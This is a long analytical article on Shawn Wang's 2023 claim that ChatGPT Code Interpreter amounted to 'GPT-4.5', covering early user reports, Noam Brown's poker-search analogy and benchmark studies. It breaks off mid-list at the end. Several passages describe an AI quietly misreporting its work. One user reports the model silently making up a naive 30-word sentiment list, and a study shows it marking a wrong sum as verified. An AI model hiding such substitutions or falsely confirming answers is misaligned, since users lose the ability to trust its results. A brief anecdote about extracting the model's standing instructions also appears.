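# Shawn Wang's 2023 claim that ChatGPT Code Interpreter amounted to "GPT-4.5"

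## What Code Interpreter did and why Wang called it GPT-4.5

Code Interpreter was a mode of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in which the language model GPT-4 could write Python programs, run them and correct its own errors. In July 2023, OpenAI made it available to all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month. Within days, Shawn Wang published the essay *Code Interpreter == GPT 4.5* in Latent Space. He argued that subscribers had in effect received a new model, half a version beyond GPT-4, although OpenAI had not announced one.

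Wang, better known online as swyx, runs the newsletter and podcast Latent Space for programmers who build products on AI models. His co-host is Alessio Fanelli, a partner and chief technology officer at the investment firm Decibel. The essay came out with a recording of a live Twitter discussion that Wang had helped convene that weekend. Simon Willison, a programmer who spoke in the discussion, linked to both on 10 July in *Latent Space* (2023), a short post on his blog.

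### How the mode worked

A language model on its own only produces text. Ordinary GPT-4 could write a program to plot a company's sales, but the user then had to copy the program to a computer, run it there and paste any error message back into the chat. Code Interpreter took over that errand:

1. The user chose Code Interpreter from the menu of models, typed a request and, if the task needed one, uploaded a file.
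2. The model wrote some Python into a Jupyter notebook, a document in which code runs block by block and later blocks can use the results of earlier ones.
3. A sandbox, meaning an isolated computer environment on OpenAI's side, ran the block and returned its output, or the error message if the code crashed.
4. The model read that text as part of the conversation. It then repaired the code, went on to the next step, asked the user to choose between options, or gave its answer.

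Code Interpreter could repeatedly write code, run it and read the output without the user stepping in. Willison had watched it make four or five attempts before it reached a working solution.

OpenAI had announced the feature on 23 March 2023, in *ChatGPT plugins*, as one of two plugins it hosted itself (the other was a web browser). It likened the tool to "a very eager junior programmer" and suggested using it to solve mathematical problems, analyse and chart data, and convert files between formats. Small groups of testers had access from April to June. The general release ran from 6 to 8 July and reached, by Wang's estimate, about two million subscribers, though he admitted in a footnote that he had no public source for the number.

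According to Wang's essay, users could upload and download files of up to 100 megabytes, including spreadsheets, images, video and whole code repositories in a zip file. The sandbox came with more than 330 Python libraries, among them pandas for data analysis, matplotlib for charts and Tesseract-based software for reading text in images. It had no internet connection. OpenAI said this was a safety measure to keep code written by a model from having unintended effects in the outside world, and conceded that it made the sandbox less useful.

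Arithmetic is the simplest example of what the sandbox added. The product of 48,371 and 9,264 is 448,108,944. A language model writes its answer from left to right in tokens, chunks of text that may each hold several digits, so it has to write "448" first. But those digits depend on the whole calculation. The products of 48,371 with 9,000, 200 and 60 add up to 447,915,460, and only the smallest piece, 48,371 × 4, brings the total above 448 million. A model that answers directly must do all of this internally, without writing out the intermediate steps. With Code Interpreter, it only has to write one line, `print(48371 * 9264)`, and copy the result.

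Fanelli made the same point a few weeks later in Latent Space's *Summer AI Technical Roundup* (2023). He said that the way models split digits into tokens makes numbers hard for them, and that the interpreter turns a question about numbers into a question about writing code. GPT-4 was already good at writing code. It could still set up the wrong calculation, and the sandbox would then run that calculation correctly and return a wrong answer.

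### The argument from version numbers

Wang began his essay by writing that software version numbers are mostly marketing. Windows went from 3.0 to 95 to advertise a redesign, and Microsoft Excel skipped from 5 to 7 to match the rest of Office. He proposed a loose rule for AI models, under which a minor step, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion going from 1.4 to 1.5, should probably mean that the developer trained the same model further.

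Wang's precedent for the name was GPT-3.5. According to Wang, OpenAI introduced that name when it launched ChatGPT and applied it retroactively to two existing models, text-davinci-003 and code-davinci-002. He thought the name marked two changes. These models were much better than the GPT-3 of 2020 because they had been trained on code, to follow instructions, and on human judgements of their answers, and chat was now the way people would use such systems. He argued that Code Interpreter was likewise both a large improvement on GPT-4 and a new way of working with a model, and was therefore GPT-4.5, whatever OpenAI called it.

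The GPT-3.5 precedent fits less neatly than Wang suggested. By his own account, those models had improved because OpenAI trained them differently, and developers got the improvement wherever they used them. Much of what was new in July 2023 was outside the model, in a computer that ran Python. Wang recognized this, writing that the release combined a new sandbox with a new model and that people kept noticing only one of them. Before July, testers had mostly discussed what they could do in the sandbox. After the general release, discussion shifted to the model, which seemed better than the then-current GPT-4 at writing code, working through several steps unaided and stopping to ask when necessary. Wang attributed the failure of most open-source imitations to the lack of a comparable model, since the sandbox was easy to copy.

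His claim therefore has four parts, and any of them could be right while the others are wrong:

- The product claim: GPT-4 with code execution could do as much more than plain GPT-4 as one would expect of a new version.
- The model claim: the model behind Code Interpreter was better than ordinary GPT-4 even when it ran no code. Wang wrote that without the sandbox it was "effectively 'GPT 4.5' in model quality alone".
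- The compute forecast: the next large gains in AI would come from inference-time compute, the computation a system spends while it answers a question, and less from making the training run bigger.
- The naming forecast: if OpenAI ever offered the model to developers through an API (a programming interface), it would officially name it GPT-4.5, again retroactively. Wang said he was willing to bet on this. OpenAI did use the name in the end, for a different model.

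The two hosts gave different reasons for the label. Fanelli thought it was justified because a user with Code Interpreter would get more done, whether or not there was a new model underneath. Wang said he was convinced by people who had tried the mode on tasks unrelated to code and found it better.

Wang inferred that the model itself had improved. Some heavy users insisted that GPT-4 had got worse since the spring, but they reported that Code Interpreter matched the original even when it wrote no code. Wang supposed that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to write code, and that this had raised the quality of everything else it wrote. He cited research and GPT-3.5's origins in a code model as signs that this happens. Even if all the users' reports were accurate, they would show only a return to GPT-4's original quality. Calling the mode "GPT-4.5" would require evidence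 that it beat GPT-4 at its best. Wang conceded that his idea was hard to falsify without an API for running standard tests.

### Code as the remedy

Wang's claim rested on a view about design that he had held for some time and called "Code Core". Language models are bad at arithmetic, cut off from the outside world, slow, expensive and hard to inspect. He thought the best way to patch these faults was to let the model write code that does the work outside the model. He traced the idea to a 2022 prompt in which the engineer Riley Goodside began by telling GPT-3 that it could not do maths. The fullest version he knew was Voyager, a system from the chip company Nvidia that plays the computer game Minecraft by writing programs.

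Wang saw a difficulty in generalising from Minecraft, because the real world is less predictable, worse documented and slower to show whether an action worked. Several agents of the time (systems in which a model chooses actions, sees their results and decides what to do next) operated directly on the user's own browser or desktop, where a mistake could be catastrophic. A model can fail in a sandbox first, which is why Wang expected an industry of "agent clouds" that would rent out sandboxes for models to work in.

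Wang also used this distinction to decide which releases deserved a new version number. In June 2023 OpenAI had updated its models so they could call functions in a developer's software. Wang thought, with some hesitation, that the update did not qualify, because the language model was still central and code was an accessory.

Code execution relates to the compute forecast because it lets a model spend more time on harder questions. Wang wrote that GPT-3 takes about as long to answer whether a ball is round as whether P equals NP, a notoriously hard question in computer science, whereas a person would think longer about the harder one. Researchers had already found that models do better when a prompt tells them to reason step by step, which makes them write more and so compute more before they answer. Code Interpreter added to this computation, since a hard task led it to write more blocks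 of code, read more output and make more repairs. Wang offered this as a reply to critics who had asked whether OpenAI had run out of ideas, after a rumour that GPT-4 was merely eight smaller models joined together.

### Where the "1000x" came from

The essay's subtitle credits Code Interpreter with "a 1000x capabilities leap". Wang had no measurements to support this figure, and in a footnote he asked any reader who could run a standard benchmark on Code Interpreter to get in touch. Latent Space has also published the essay under another subtitle, which mentions "Code Core" architectures and omits the 1000x figure.

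The figure comes from a remark about poker by Noam Brown, a researcher who joined OpenAI shortly before the essay appeared. Brown had earlier built Libratus, a program that beat four leading professionals in 2017. Wang quoted him as saying that a little search during play was "the equivalent of making your pre-computed strategy 1000x bigger".

Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018) puts the number of decision points in the two-player game at 10<sup>161</sup>, far too many to work through even once. So before the match Libratus computed a "blueprint", a strategy for a simplified game in which similar bets count as the same bet and similar hands share one plan. For the final betting round, it sorted 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups. The "search" in Brown's remark refers to what Libratus did during play. Once a hand reached the third of the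 four betting rounds, Libratus built a detailed model of only the part of the game still ahead and solved it, treating every hand separately.

Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, roughly how much a strategy loses to an opponent who knows it and plays perfectly against it. In three smaller versions of poker, solving the last round during play cut exploitability by a factor of four to five. In another, computing a new response to each unexpected bet, instead of rounding the bet to a familiar one as earlier programs did, cut exploitability from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. In the full game, the blueprint alone lost to the best earlier program by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which was within the margin of error. With search, Libratus won by 63.

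Brown's factor of 1,000 measures how much bigger the precomputed strategy would have had to be to play equally well without search. He did not say that search made play a thousand times better, and it didn't. Where each doubling in size adds only a little skill, a factor of 1,000 in size can correspond to a fairly modest improvement in play. The subtitle presented this equivalence in size as a leap in capabilities, which is a different quantity even for poker.

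Estimates of how much training a given amount of inference is worth have varied. In the August podcast Wang said that extra time spent on inference was worth about 10,000 times as much in training. VentureBeat reported a talk that Brown gave after September 2024, in which he said that twenty seconds of thought matched a model scaled up 100,000 times and trained for 100,000 times as long. The notes for Brown's appearance on Wang's show, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), gave a range of 1,000 to 10,000. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides for Stanford, linked the scaling chart to "a medium-sized poker game" from a 2017 paper. The multiplier presumably depends on the game, the thinking time and the point on the curve where it is measured.

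Search clearly saved a great deal of computation in poker. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) calls it the key breakthrough behind Libratus, and reports that a program using an improved form of it beat two earlier champion programs while running on an ordinary four-core processor. But several things that made search work in poker are missing when a model writes Python.

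Libratus had the exact rules of its game and could score every possible ending in chips. A Python sandbox can show whether a program ran, but not whether it answered the question. If a spreadsheet marks missing sales figures with a zero and the model averages the column, the code runs without errors, but the average is too low and nothing in the output prompts a second attempt. In a later interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Brown tied the value of search to how easily one can recognise a good result. His example was a faster way of sorting a list, which anyone can confirm by timing it. Much of the work people gave Code Interpreter had no such test.

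Brown and Sandholm also proved that, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, solving part of the game during play cannot make the overall strategy much worse, provided that the estimates taken from the blueprint are roughly right. No such theorem covers a model rewriting its own program, and a repair can introduce a new mistake. Libratus considered every hand the opponent might hold and kept refining its answer, whereas Code Interpreter typically wrote one program, checked the result and fixed the program if it had crashed.

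The multiplication from earlier fits the poker analogy worst of all. The sandbox gets 448,108,944 right because a processor multiplies exactly, and it does so with far less computation than the model uses to write a single token. The gain comes from using a better tool for the job. Wang's phrase "code augmented inference" covers both this case and a model working longer on a hard problem, but only the second resembles what Libratus did. Success at arithmetic or file conversion therefore supports the product claim but has little bearing on the compute forecast.

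Brown's own claims had been more cautious than the subtitle. Five months before the essay, in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023), he said that the methods used in poker and Go had always been "relatively domain specific", and that how to use extra computation effectively in a language model was a big open question. He expected huge gains for whoever answered it. The simple methods available at the time soon stopped helping. In his Stanford slides, Brown gives the example of Minerva, a Google model whose score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent when it produced many solutions and took the most common one. The score stopped improving before the model reached 100 attempts.

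## What early users reported and how others reacted

The live discussion accompanying Wang's essay was a Twitter Space, an audio conversation in which hosts can invite listeners to speak. It took place on 8 July 2023, the day OpenAI finished the rollout, and lasted just over two hours. By the time Latent Space published the recording, 17,000 people had tuned in.

Wang hosted the Space with Alex Volkov, who ran a weekly discussion of AI news called ThursdAI. Fanelli and Shyamal Anadkat, an OpenAI employee, also took part. Aravind Srinivas, founder of the AI search company Perplexity, and Alex Graveley, creator of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, joined later. Wang had received access to Code Interpreter the day before. Willison had used it almost daily for a couple of months, and most of the detailed examples are his. Several speakers often share one label in the transcript, so it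 is not always certain who is speaking.

These were enthusiasts who spent part of a Saturday discussing a new tool. Wang wrote that, before the rollout, fewer than one in ten of the AI-minded people he met in San Francisco knew about it.

### Work that went well

Willison's fullest example came from data journalism. A Whole Foods supermarket in San Francisco had closed after a reported thousand police calls in a year and a half, and he wanted to know whether that number was unusual. He uploaded a log of about 250,000 police calls and gave the coordinates of the shop and a similar-sized Safeway a mile or two away. Then he asked, in plain English, for the number of calls within 500 metres of each shop, plotted over time. The model wrote a function to compute distances from coordinates, filtered the log, counted the calls by month and drew a chart with a line for each shop. There were many more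 calls near the Whole Foods. Willison said this took two minutes and would have taken him half an hour to an hour.

The time saved is easier to accept than the conclusion about crime. A 500-metre circle includes the surrounding streets as well as the shop, and comparing the shop with only one other supermarket cannot show what is normal. Willison chose that comparison himself, and Code Interpreter carried it out as he asked.

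In programming, Willison valued the unprompted retries most. Ordinary ChatGPT often called functions that do not exist, and the retries caught such mistakes. Willison wanted a nested table of contents for a web page with three levels of headings. In 30 seconds, the model wrote about 15 lines of Python and corrected its counting errors, which he said he would have made too. He estimated that the job would have taken him five to ten minutes and said he might have left the table out without the tool.

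A larger project was Symbex, a tool that searches Python code for functions and other named parts. It depends on a Python module that turns a program into a tree of its components. Willison had never learned to use the module and expected that to take a full day. Code Interpreter wrote and tested the code that used it, and he released the finished tool as open-source software. He said he would not have had the patience to build Symbex otherwise.

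Taken at face value, Willison's figures mean that Code Interpreter made the police log and table of contents tasks ten to thirty times faster. He estimated from experience how long they would have taken without it, and he was describing tasks that had suited the tool. Still, he had been programming for 25 years and could judge whether the code was good.

Code Interpreter let people who could not program do work that they often would not have done otherwise. Anadkat described a brother-in-law with no programming background who analysed financial spreadsheets within an hour of first trying the mode. Anadkat worked for OpenAI and was describing a relative, but Willison had independently come to a similar view. Willison had worried that only experts would get much out of Code Interpreter, but changed his mind after seeing what Ethan Mollick, a management professor who does not program, had done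 with it.

Another participant, Daniel Wilson, tested every new tool by having it reproduce a scanned page from an old grammar of a Nigerian language. Code Interpreter did best, with four or five mistakes, and beat GPT-4's own image-reading feature, which was not yet on general release. The sandbox's text-recognition software presumably read the page. If so, Code Interpreter improved on GPT-4 here without any improvement in the language model.

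### Doubts and limits

Srinivas, who had not yet tried Code Interpreter, said he was "pretty skeptical" that it added much for people who already knew how to code. His doubt came from Perplexity's early days, when the company had let users chart Twitter data with an older OpenAI model and had learned how hard it was to make such a feature reliable. He did expect the new mode to work well, since GPT-4 was a stronger model. Willison answered him with the table of contents and Symbex. These are good counterexamples for work that an expert finds tedious or unfamiliar, but neither shows a gain on the programming that an expert does fluently every day.

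A more damaging account came from a participant who had used the mode for months, evidently Alex Reibman, who was building a tool to find out why AI agents fail. He said he had been "blown away" at first but now almost never used it. It had split a video into frames and cropped them very well, but the sandbox's memory could hold only a short clip, so he tested the code in ChatGPT and ran it on the full video on his own machine. If he worked there for half an hour, the ChatGPT session expired and he had to start again, and the model might not write the same code the second time. The limits depended on the job, since another participant uploaded a 19-megabyte video while he was speaking and had it cut into three pieces without trouble.

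Wang had run into a related fault. When the sandbox reset, the uploaded files disappeared but the conversation remained, and the model kept writing code for the missing files. Willison had also seen it repeat the same failed fix until he stopped it. At other times it responded, wrongly, that it lacked an ability. Wang at first thought OpenAI had removed the drawing function, because the model responded that it could not draw.

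A participant called Gabriel described a less obvious drawback of the retries. He asked for a sentiment analysis, which sorts text into positive and negative. The model chose a standard library that needed a word list from the internet, but could not download the list, so it made up its own list of about 30 positive words. When Gabriel repeated the request the next day, the same download failed, but the model switched to another library that was already installed. He got a result on both days, but the first came from a method he called "super naive", which a user could not have detected from the final answer alone.

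Gabriel also thought the upload limit hindered business analysis, the use he considered most promising. Analysts often discover which data they need as they work, but Code Interpreter made them choose a file first. Willison replied that most business questions fit into 100 megabytes once someone has extracted the relevant records. Gabriel agreed that this solved much of the problem, but pointed out that extracting the records already settles part of the question.

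Graveley had used the mode only a little and was interested in what OpenAI would learn from it. Earlier coding models produced programs with no sign of whether they worked. With Code Interpreter, OpenAI could see which programs ran, how the model fixed the others and what users criticised. He called this perhaps the most valuable training data in the world and expected it to make OpenAI's models much better at writing code.

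### Whether the model itself was better

Several speakers suspected that Code Interpreter ran on a different model from ordinary GPT-4. Willison had got it to print what looked like part of its standing instructions, which he thought were too slight to explain why it worked so well. He concluded that OpenAI had fine-tuned a model for it. Another participant had inspected the browser's requests to OpenAI and found that they went to a separate endpoint and gave a new model name ending in "interpreter". This participant was nearly certain that Code Interpreter used a different model.

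The endpoint shows that OpenAI handled these requests separately, which is consistent with fine-tuning. But a company can also use a separate name for the same model with different instructions and tools, and in either case the name is not evidence of quality.

Gabriel was again the main source on quality. He had been using Code Interpreter for essays and general questions that involved no code. In July he reran prompts he had kept from April. Default GPT-4 gave clearly worse answers than before, while Code Interpreter's answers were similar to the old ones.

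Willison was sceptical because, he said, the same prompt gives different answers on different runs and might produce three good ones and two bad ones out of five. Gabriel's April answer could have been lucky. At those odds, even if all three settings were equally capable, a prompt run once in each would give a good answer in April, a bad one in the default mode and a good one in Code Interpreter about one time in seven (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144). The same pattern across many prompts would be hard to attribute to luck. Gabriel offered to share his comparisons but did not say how many there were, and Willison urged him to publish them in detail.

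If the difference was real, one possible explanation came from Volkov, who suggested that Code Interpreter might descend from an earlier version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had begun to fine-tune before it made later changes to the default model. Willison found this plausible and suspected that the mode for plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, had a similar origin. If the default model had since got worse, both would have kept the older quality until OpenAI repeated the fine-tuning on a newer version. Code Interpreter's age would then explain why it wrote better prose than the default, without Wang's theory that training on code had improved its prose.

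According to Wang's essay, Logan Kilpatrick, who dealt with developers for OpenAI, denied that the GPT-4 the company served had changed. Researchers soon ran repeatable tests to check whether it had. In *CodeInterpreter*, the thread he wrote after the Space, Volkov (2023) nevertheless listed access to "the older, better" GPT-4 among the mode's capabilities, though he described the explanation itself only as likely.

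Gabriel then found a simpler difference between the modes by pasting in passages of known length until ChatGPT refused them. Code Interpreter accepted about 8,000 tokens and default GPT-4 about 4,000. The test measured only the longest message each mode would take, but it suggests that Code Interpreter had twice the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Willison believed that GPT-4 had also had an 8,000-token window in April. If he was right, both settings that Gabriel rated highly, Code Interpreter and the April GPT-4, had a larger window than the one he rated poorly.

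The window has to hold the earlier conversation, the new question and the answer. In a long exchange, the default mode would lose track of early material sooner, so a user might well think the model less capable. Gabriel said his comparison involved "generating a lot of text", so the limit could have mattered, though it would hardly affect a one-line request for a short essay. The plugins mode, which he had also used for ordinary writing, accepted 8,000 tokens as well. If its prose was just as good, training to write Python probably wasn't the cause, but a larger window or an older model could explain the quality of the prose in both modes.

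In a blog post of 10 July, *Is ChatGPT Code Interpreter GPT-4.5 In Disguise?*, a developer reported that he had accidentally left Code Interpreter on during some writing work and thought the results were noticeably better than usual. He then tried two short prompts with and without Code Interpreter, one asking for an article on the merits of teaching monkeys to program and the other for an analysis of why Germany lost the Second World War. He preferred Code Interpreter both times, finding its article better structured and its analysis more detailed. The context window probably does not explain the difference, because the prompts were short.

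The author compared the modes on only two prompts and knew which mode had written each answer. If he had chosen between the answers at random, Code Interpreter would have won both comparisons a quarter of the time. He also counted extra detail as a merit, which another reader might not. He acknowledges in the post that the result might be "sheer luck" and that he might have seen what he wanted to see.

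One participant in the Space called the switch from ordinary GPT-4 to Code Interpreter a regression for filling in a table of superheroes. The model already knew the facts, but it kept trying to write code, which could not supply them. Willison said he used ordinary GPT-4 for such work and then uploaded the result to Code Interpreter. A model trained to use Python may well do so when it should simply answer, so better performance on data analysis may not carry over to other tasks.

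### Reactions beyond the discussion

Much of the early praise came from people with a connection to OpenAI. Wang quoted Andrej Karpathy, who called the mode "your personal data analyst" and expected users to need time to discover all it could do. He also quoted a poster known as roon, who thought it might be a "world changing, GDP shifting product". Wang said in a footnote that both worked at OpenAI.

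Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, was an outsider, but OpenAI had given him early access as a researcher. Pastis (2023) reported in *Wharton professor says ‘things that took me weeks to master in my PhD’…* that Mollick thought the mode did in seconds what he had spent weeks learning as a doctoral student. He gave it data on superheroes, which it cleaned and merged before building a model to predict a hero's powers from other characteristics. He said that it made fewer errors than he would expect from a human analyst and that he would no longer do a data project without it, but that human supervision was "still vital".

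Mollick thought Code Interpreter was less likely to make things up than ordinary ChatGPT, because Python reports errors. But Gabriel's list of 30 words ran without an error, so Mollick's supervision would have to catch cases like that.

Ordinary users had mixed results. OpenAI had opened a forum for their experiments on the chat service Discord, and the trade publication CIO Dive looked through the posts in July. Code Interpreter seemed to do best at turning data sets into graphs. Users had also made animated images and analysed spreadsheets with it, but one found that it had trouble combining two pictures.

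In a thread called *Is online AI practical long term?* on OpenAI's user forum, one critic wrote that people who relied on Code Interpreter were "shooting themselves in the foot" and should work with plain GPT-4 and learn something along the way. Another user replied that people had said the same about calculators in the 1980s. The critic, who did not dispute that the tool got work done, answered that children still have to learn their times tables.

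A reader who commented on Wang's essay accepted that Code Interpreter was a breakthrough. The reader said it had found eager users within hours of a quiet release, while few people had taken to ChatGPT's plugins despite a heavily publicized launch. The idea of an unannounced new model also came up elsewhere that month, when the This Day in AI Podcast asked whether Code Interpreter might be the foundation of GPT-4.5 or even GPT-5.

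### Why OpenAI did not use the name

In August, Wang and Fanelli discussed the label again in a joint episode with another podcast, *The AI Breakdown*. Wang was struck by how quietly OpenAI had released the mode, with a post on its support forum but none on its blog. He thought the modest name might be hiding progress the company had not disclosed. According to Latent Space's transcript, he said the leading theory about the company's silence was that the name "GPT-4.5" would have angered AI safety advocates, who worried about the release of ever more capable models.

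Fanelli thought users could get enough extra done to justify the name, but he saw a political reason for OpenAI to avoid it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company was not training GPT-4's successor, and Fanelli joked that a model called 4.5 would have sent Altman back to Congress to explain himself. The host of *The AI Breakdown* added that regulators had become much more active since the spring, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google. The host said he would be shocked if any company released a model clearly ahead of GPT-4 before the US government had given guidance.

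None of them offered evidence, such as a document or a source at the company, that these worries had influenced OpenAI's choice of name. The theory also depends on OpenAI having had a better model to conceal, which was the point in dispute. If Code Interpreter ran on a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned for one job, as Willison and Volkov supposed, OpenAI had little reason to give it a new number.

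## What controlled tests showed about code execution

Wang had asked readers of Latent Space to test Code Interpreter on BIG-bench and MMLU, two large collections of questions that researchers use to compare models. The usual testing software sends questions through an API, which Code Interpreter lacked. Within weeks, however, researchers had begun giving it mathematics and science problems directly in ChatGPT.

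### Competition mathematics with the code switched off

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the most useful experiment for separating the model's contribution from the sandbox's. The researchers used MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, and varied how much code the model could run. One prompt forbade code, another allowed a single block, a third set no limit, and a fourth told the model to solve the problem with code and then check its answer with more code.

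One problem was to find the smallest possible sum of two whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and whose least common multiple is 126. The two numbers must multiply to 6 × 126 = 756. Without code, the model chose 21 and 36 and answered 57. With one block of code, it had Python search all the pairs that multiply to 756 and answered 55, from 27 and 28. That program ran without errors but left out the condition that 6 must divide both numbers. With no limit on code, the model worked in smaller steps, included the condition and found the right answer, 60, from 18 and 42.

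In the conference version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported these results:

| What the model did | Correct on MATH |
|---|---|
| Ran no code | 60.8% |
| Ran one block of code | 67.6% |
| Ran as much code as it liked | 69.7% |
| Also checked its answer with code | 73.5% |
| Made 16 attempts, most common answer taken | 79.9% |
| Made 16 attempts with code checks, weighted vote | 84.3% |

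The researchers compared Code Interpreter's 69.7 per cent with ordinary GPT-4's 42.2 per cent, a lead of 27.5 points, and attributed its success mainly to writing and running code. But when they forbade code, the score fell by only 8.9 points, so about two-thirds of the lead remained even though the model ran almost no code.

This is the best evidence from 2023 for the model claim, but comparing it with GPT-4's 42.2 per cent overstates its strength. Other researchers had already got 50.4 and 53.9 per cent from GPT-4 with more elaborate prompts. Code Interpreter without code beat the higher figure by 6.9 points. Some of that lead may come from differences in prompting or grading, or from the code that the model occasionally ran on the hardest problems despite the ban. Zhou and colleagues took the GPT-4 scores from earlier work and did not give ordinary GPT-4 their own no-code prompt, which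 would have been the direct test. A lead in competition mathematics is also weak evidence about the essays that had impressed some early users.

The relevant figure for the product claim is the 8.9 points that code added. Most of that gain came with the first block of code. Lifting the limit on code blocks, which let the model work in stages and repair its mistakes, added only 2.1 points, although Willison had valued the unprompted repairs most. Telling the model to check its answer with code added another 3.9 points, while telling it to check in words lowered the score slightly. In one check in words, the model had added up a series wrongly, wrote that it could not do the sum without a calculator or a programming language, and then marked its answer as correct.

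The sixteen attempts are relevant to the compute forecast because taking their most common answer raised the score by 10.2 points, more than code execution had, without any new tool or training. Zhou and colleagues then weighted the votes, counting an answer as 1 if it had passed its code check, 0.5 if the check was inconclusive and 0.2 if it had failed. In their example, the correct answer was 2, the 39th decimal digit of 1/19. Six attempts gave 5, but four of those had failed their checks. Only four attempts gave 2, but three of those had passed, so 2 won the weighted vote by 3.5 to 2.3.

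Code Interpreter's lead over GPT-4 was much smaller on tests where GPT-4 already did well. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Zhou and colleagues reported 92.9 per cent for Code Interpreter and 92.0 for GPT-4. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, the closest test to what Wang had asked for, the scores were 86.8 and 82.7 per cent. Code Interpreter did poorly in some other MMLU subjects and scored less than 60 per cent in virology, where there is little to calculate.

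### Problems written for the purpose

MATH had been public since 2021, so its problems might have been in a model's training data. Davis and Aaronson avoided this by writing 105 problems of their own for *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (2023). They tested GPT-4 on these problems with Code Interpreter and, separately, with a plug-in for Wolfram Alpha, a service that does symbolic mathematics and looks up scientific data. Aaronson was on leave at OpenAI at the time.

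Code Interpreter solved 10 of 32 tedious numerical problems and scored 13.8 out of 20 on numerical problems that someone might wonder about. On 53 questions that needed no calculation, it scored 34.2, while random guessing would have earned 22.6. Wolfram Alpha's totals were similar.

The systems did best on problems that a single formula could solve. For example, Code Interpreter correctly calculated that a random 100 × 100 matrix of zeros and ones has a 28.9 per cent chance of being invertible in arithmetic modulo 2. It did worse when it had to combine several kinds of calculation or picture a spatial arrangement. One question concerned two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan and 100 miles from each other. The model answered that this was impossible, as if the lake were a point.

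Davis and Aaronson called another group of mistakes "interface" failures, in which GPT-4 had a suitable tool and used it badly or not at all. When asked when one savings account would overtake another, the model worked through the years in text and got the wrong answer, though a short Python loop would have found the right one. It estimated a tiny probability by random simulation, which rarely produces such an unlikely event. Once it ran Python just to print two numbers it had typed in. On the 53 calculation-free questions, it ran code only three times.

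Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plug-in made GPT-4 significantly stronger on such problems, which supports the product claim. But they had run few tests on GPT-4 alone and said they had no experimental evidence for the comparison. They also warned that the scores mean little by themselves because they had chosen the problems arbitrarily.

*Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) reports results on the same problems for o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The model solved 24 of the 32, 18 of the 20 and 48 of the 53, for a total of 90 out of 105, compared with 58 for Code Interpreter. Almost 14 of the 32 extra points came from the questions without calculation, on which Code Interpreter had barely used its sandbox. Better reasoning evidently fixed much that a Python sandbox could not. This favours the compute forecast,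 although o1-preview also differed from GPT-4 in its training, so the extra thinking time may not account for the whole gain.

Davis noted that the answers had been online for a year, but doubted that this affected the results much. He also tested the model on only three of twelve similar questions about the order of cities on a map and counted the other nine as correct, because it had found a method that worked for all of them.

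### Whether GPT-4 had got worse

The model claim also depends on whether ordinary GPT-4 had declined since the spring, as some users believed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in OpenAI's API, but did not test Code Interpreter.

In the first version of their paper, in July, they asked the models whether 500 numbers were prime and reported a steep fall in accuracy. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite". They concluded that neither version could do the task and that only the usual guess had changed.

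They distinguished a model's capability, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning what it does in response to a given prompt. Pretraining supplies the capabilities and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning is cheap and done often, and it can bring out a capability or suppress it. They therefore expected updates to change behaviour a lot and capability very little.

Chen and colleagues then revised their test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50, so the March version must have used a better method. This result is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's because the two tests used different kinds of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random between 1,000 and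 20,000, where about 95 per cent of composites have such a factor. A model that spots small factors and otherwise answers "prime" would do well on the random set and badly on the harder one.

Chen and colleagues prompted both versions to think step by step. The March version did so, and its answers averaged 638 characters. The June version usually wrote just the answer, in about four characters, and called nearly every number composite. When they removed the instruction, the March version scored only 59.6 per cent. Most of its advantage came from writing out its work, which is a simple form of inference-time compute.

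The results on programming also support Narayanan and Kapoor. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests as delivered fell from 52 per cent for the March version to 10 per cent for the June version, but the June version had been putting formatting marks around its code. After Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version's pass rate was 70 per cent and the March version's was still 52. The June version did slightly worse on a medical exam and far better at answering questions by searching Wikipedia, partly because the March version had often replied in a format that the search software could not read.

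Narayanan and Kapoor had good reasons to think the capabilities had survived, but they did not show that a different prompt would restore the March version's results on prime numbers. They also accepted that knowing a capability still exists may not help a user whose prompts have stopped working. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were improving or declining. Willison (2023) still thought it more likely that users were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, though he criticised OpenAI for changing its models without release notes.

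Since OpenAI had labelled the two versions separately, the comparison does not contradict Kilpatrick's denial that the company had quietly altered GPT-4. But it does offer another explanation for the praise of Code Interpreter. If the mode still wrote out its work, as the older version did, it could have given better answers than the default without being a more capable model.

### Converting a gain into training compute

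"GPT-4.5" implies that an improvement is about as large as half a version. One way to make this precise is the compute-equivalent gain, defined by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match what an added technique gives:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and measure its score without the technique.
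2. Measure its score with the technique.
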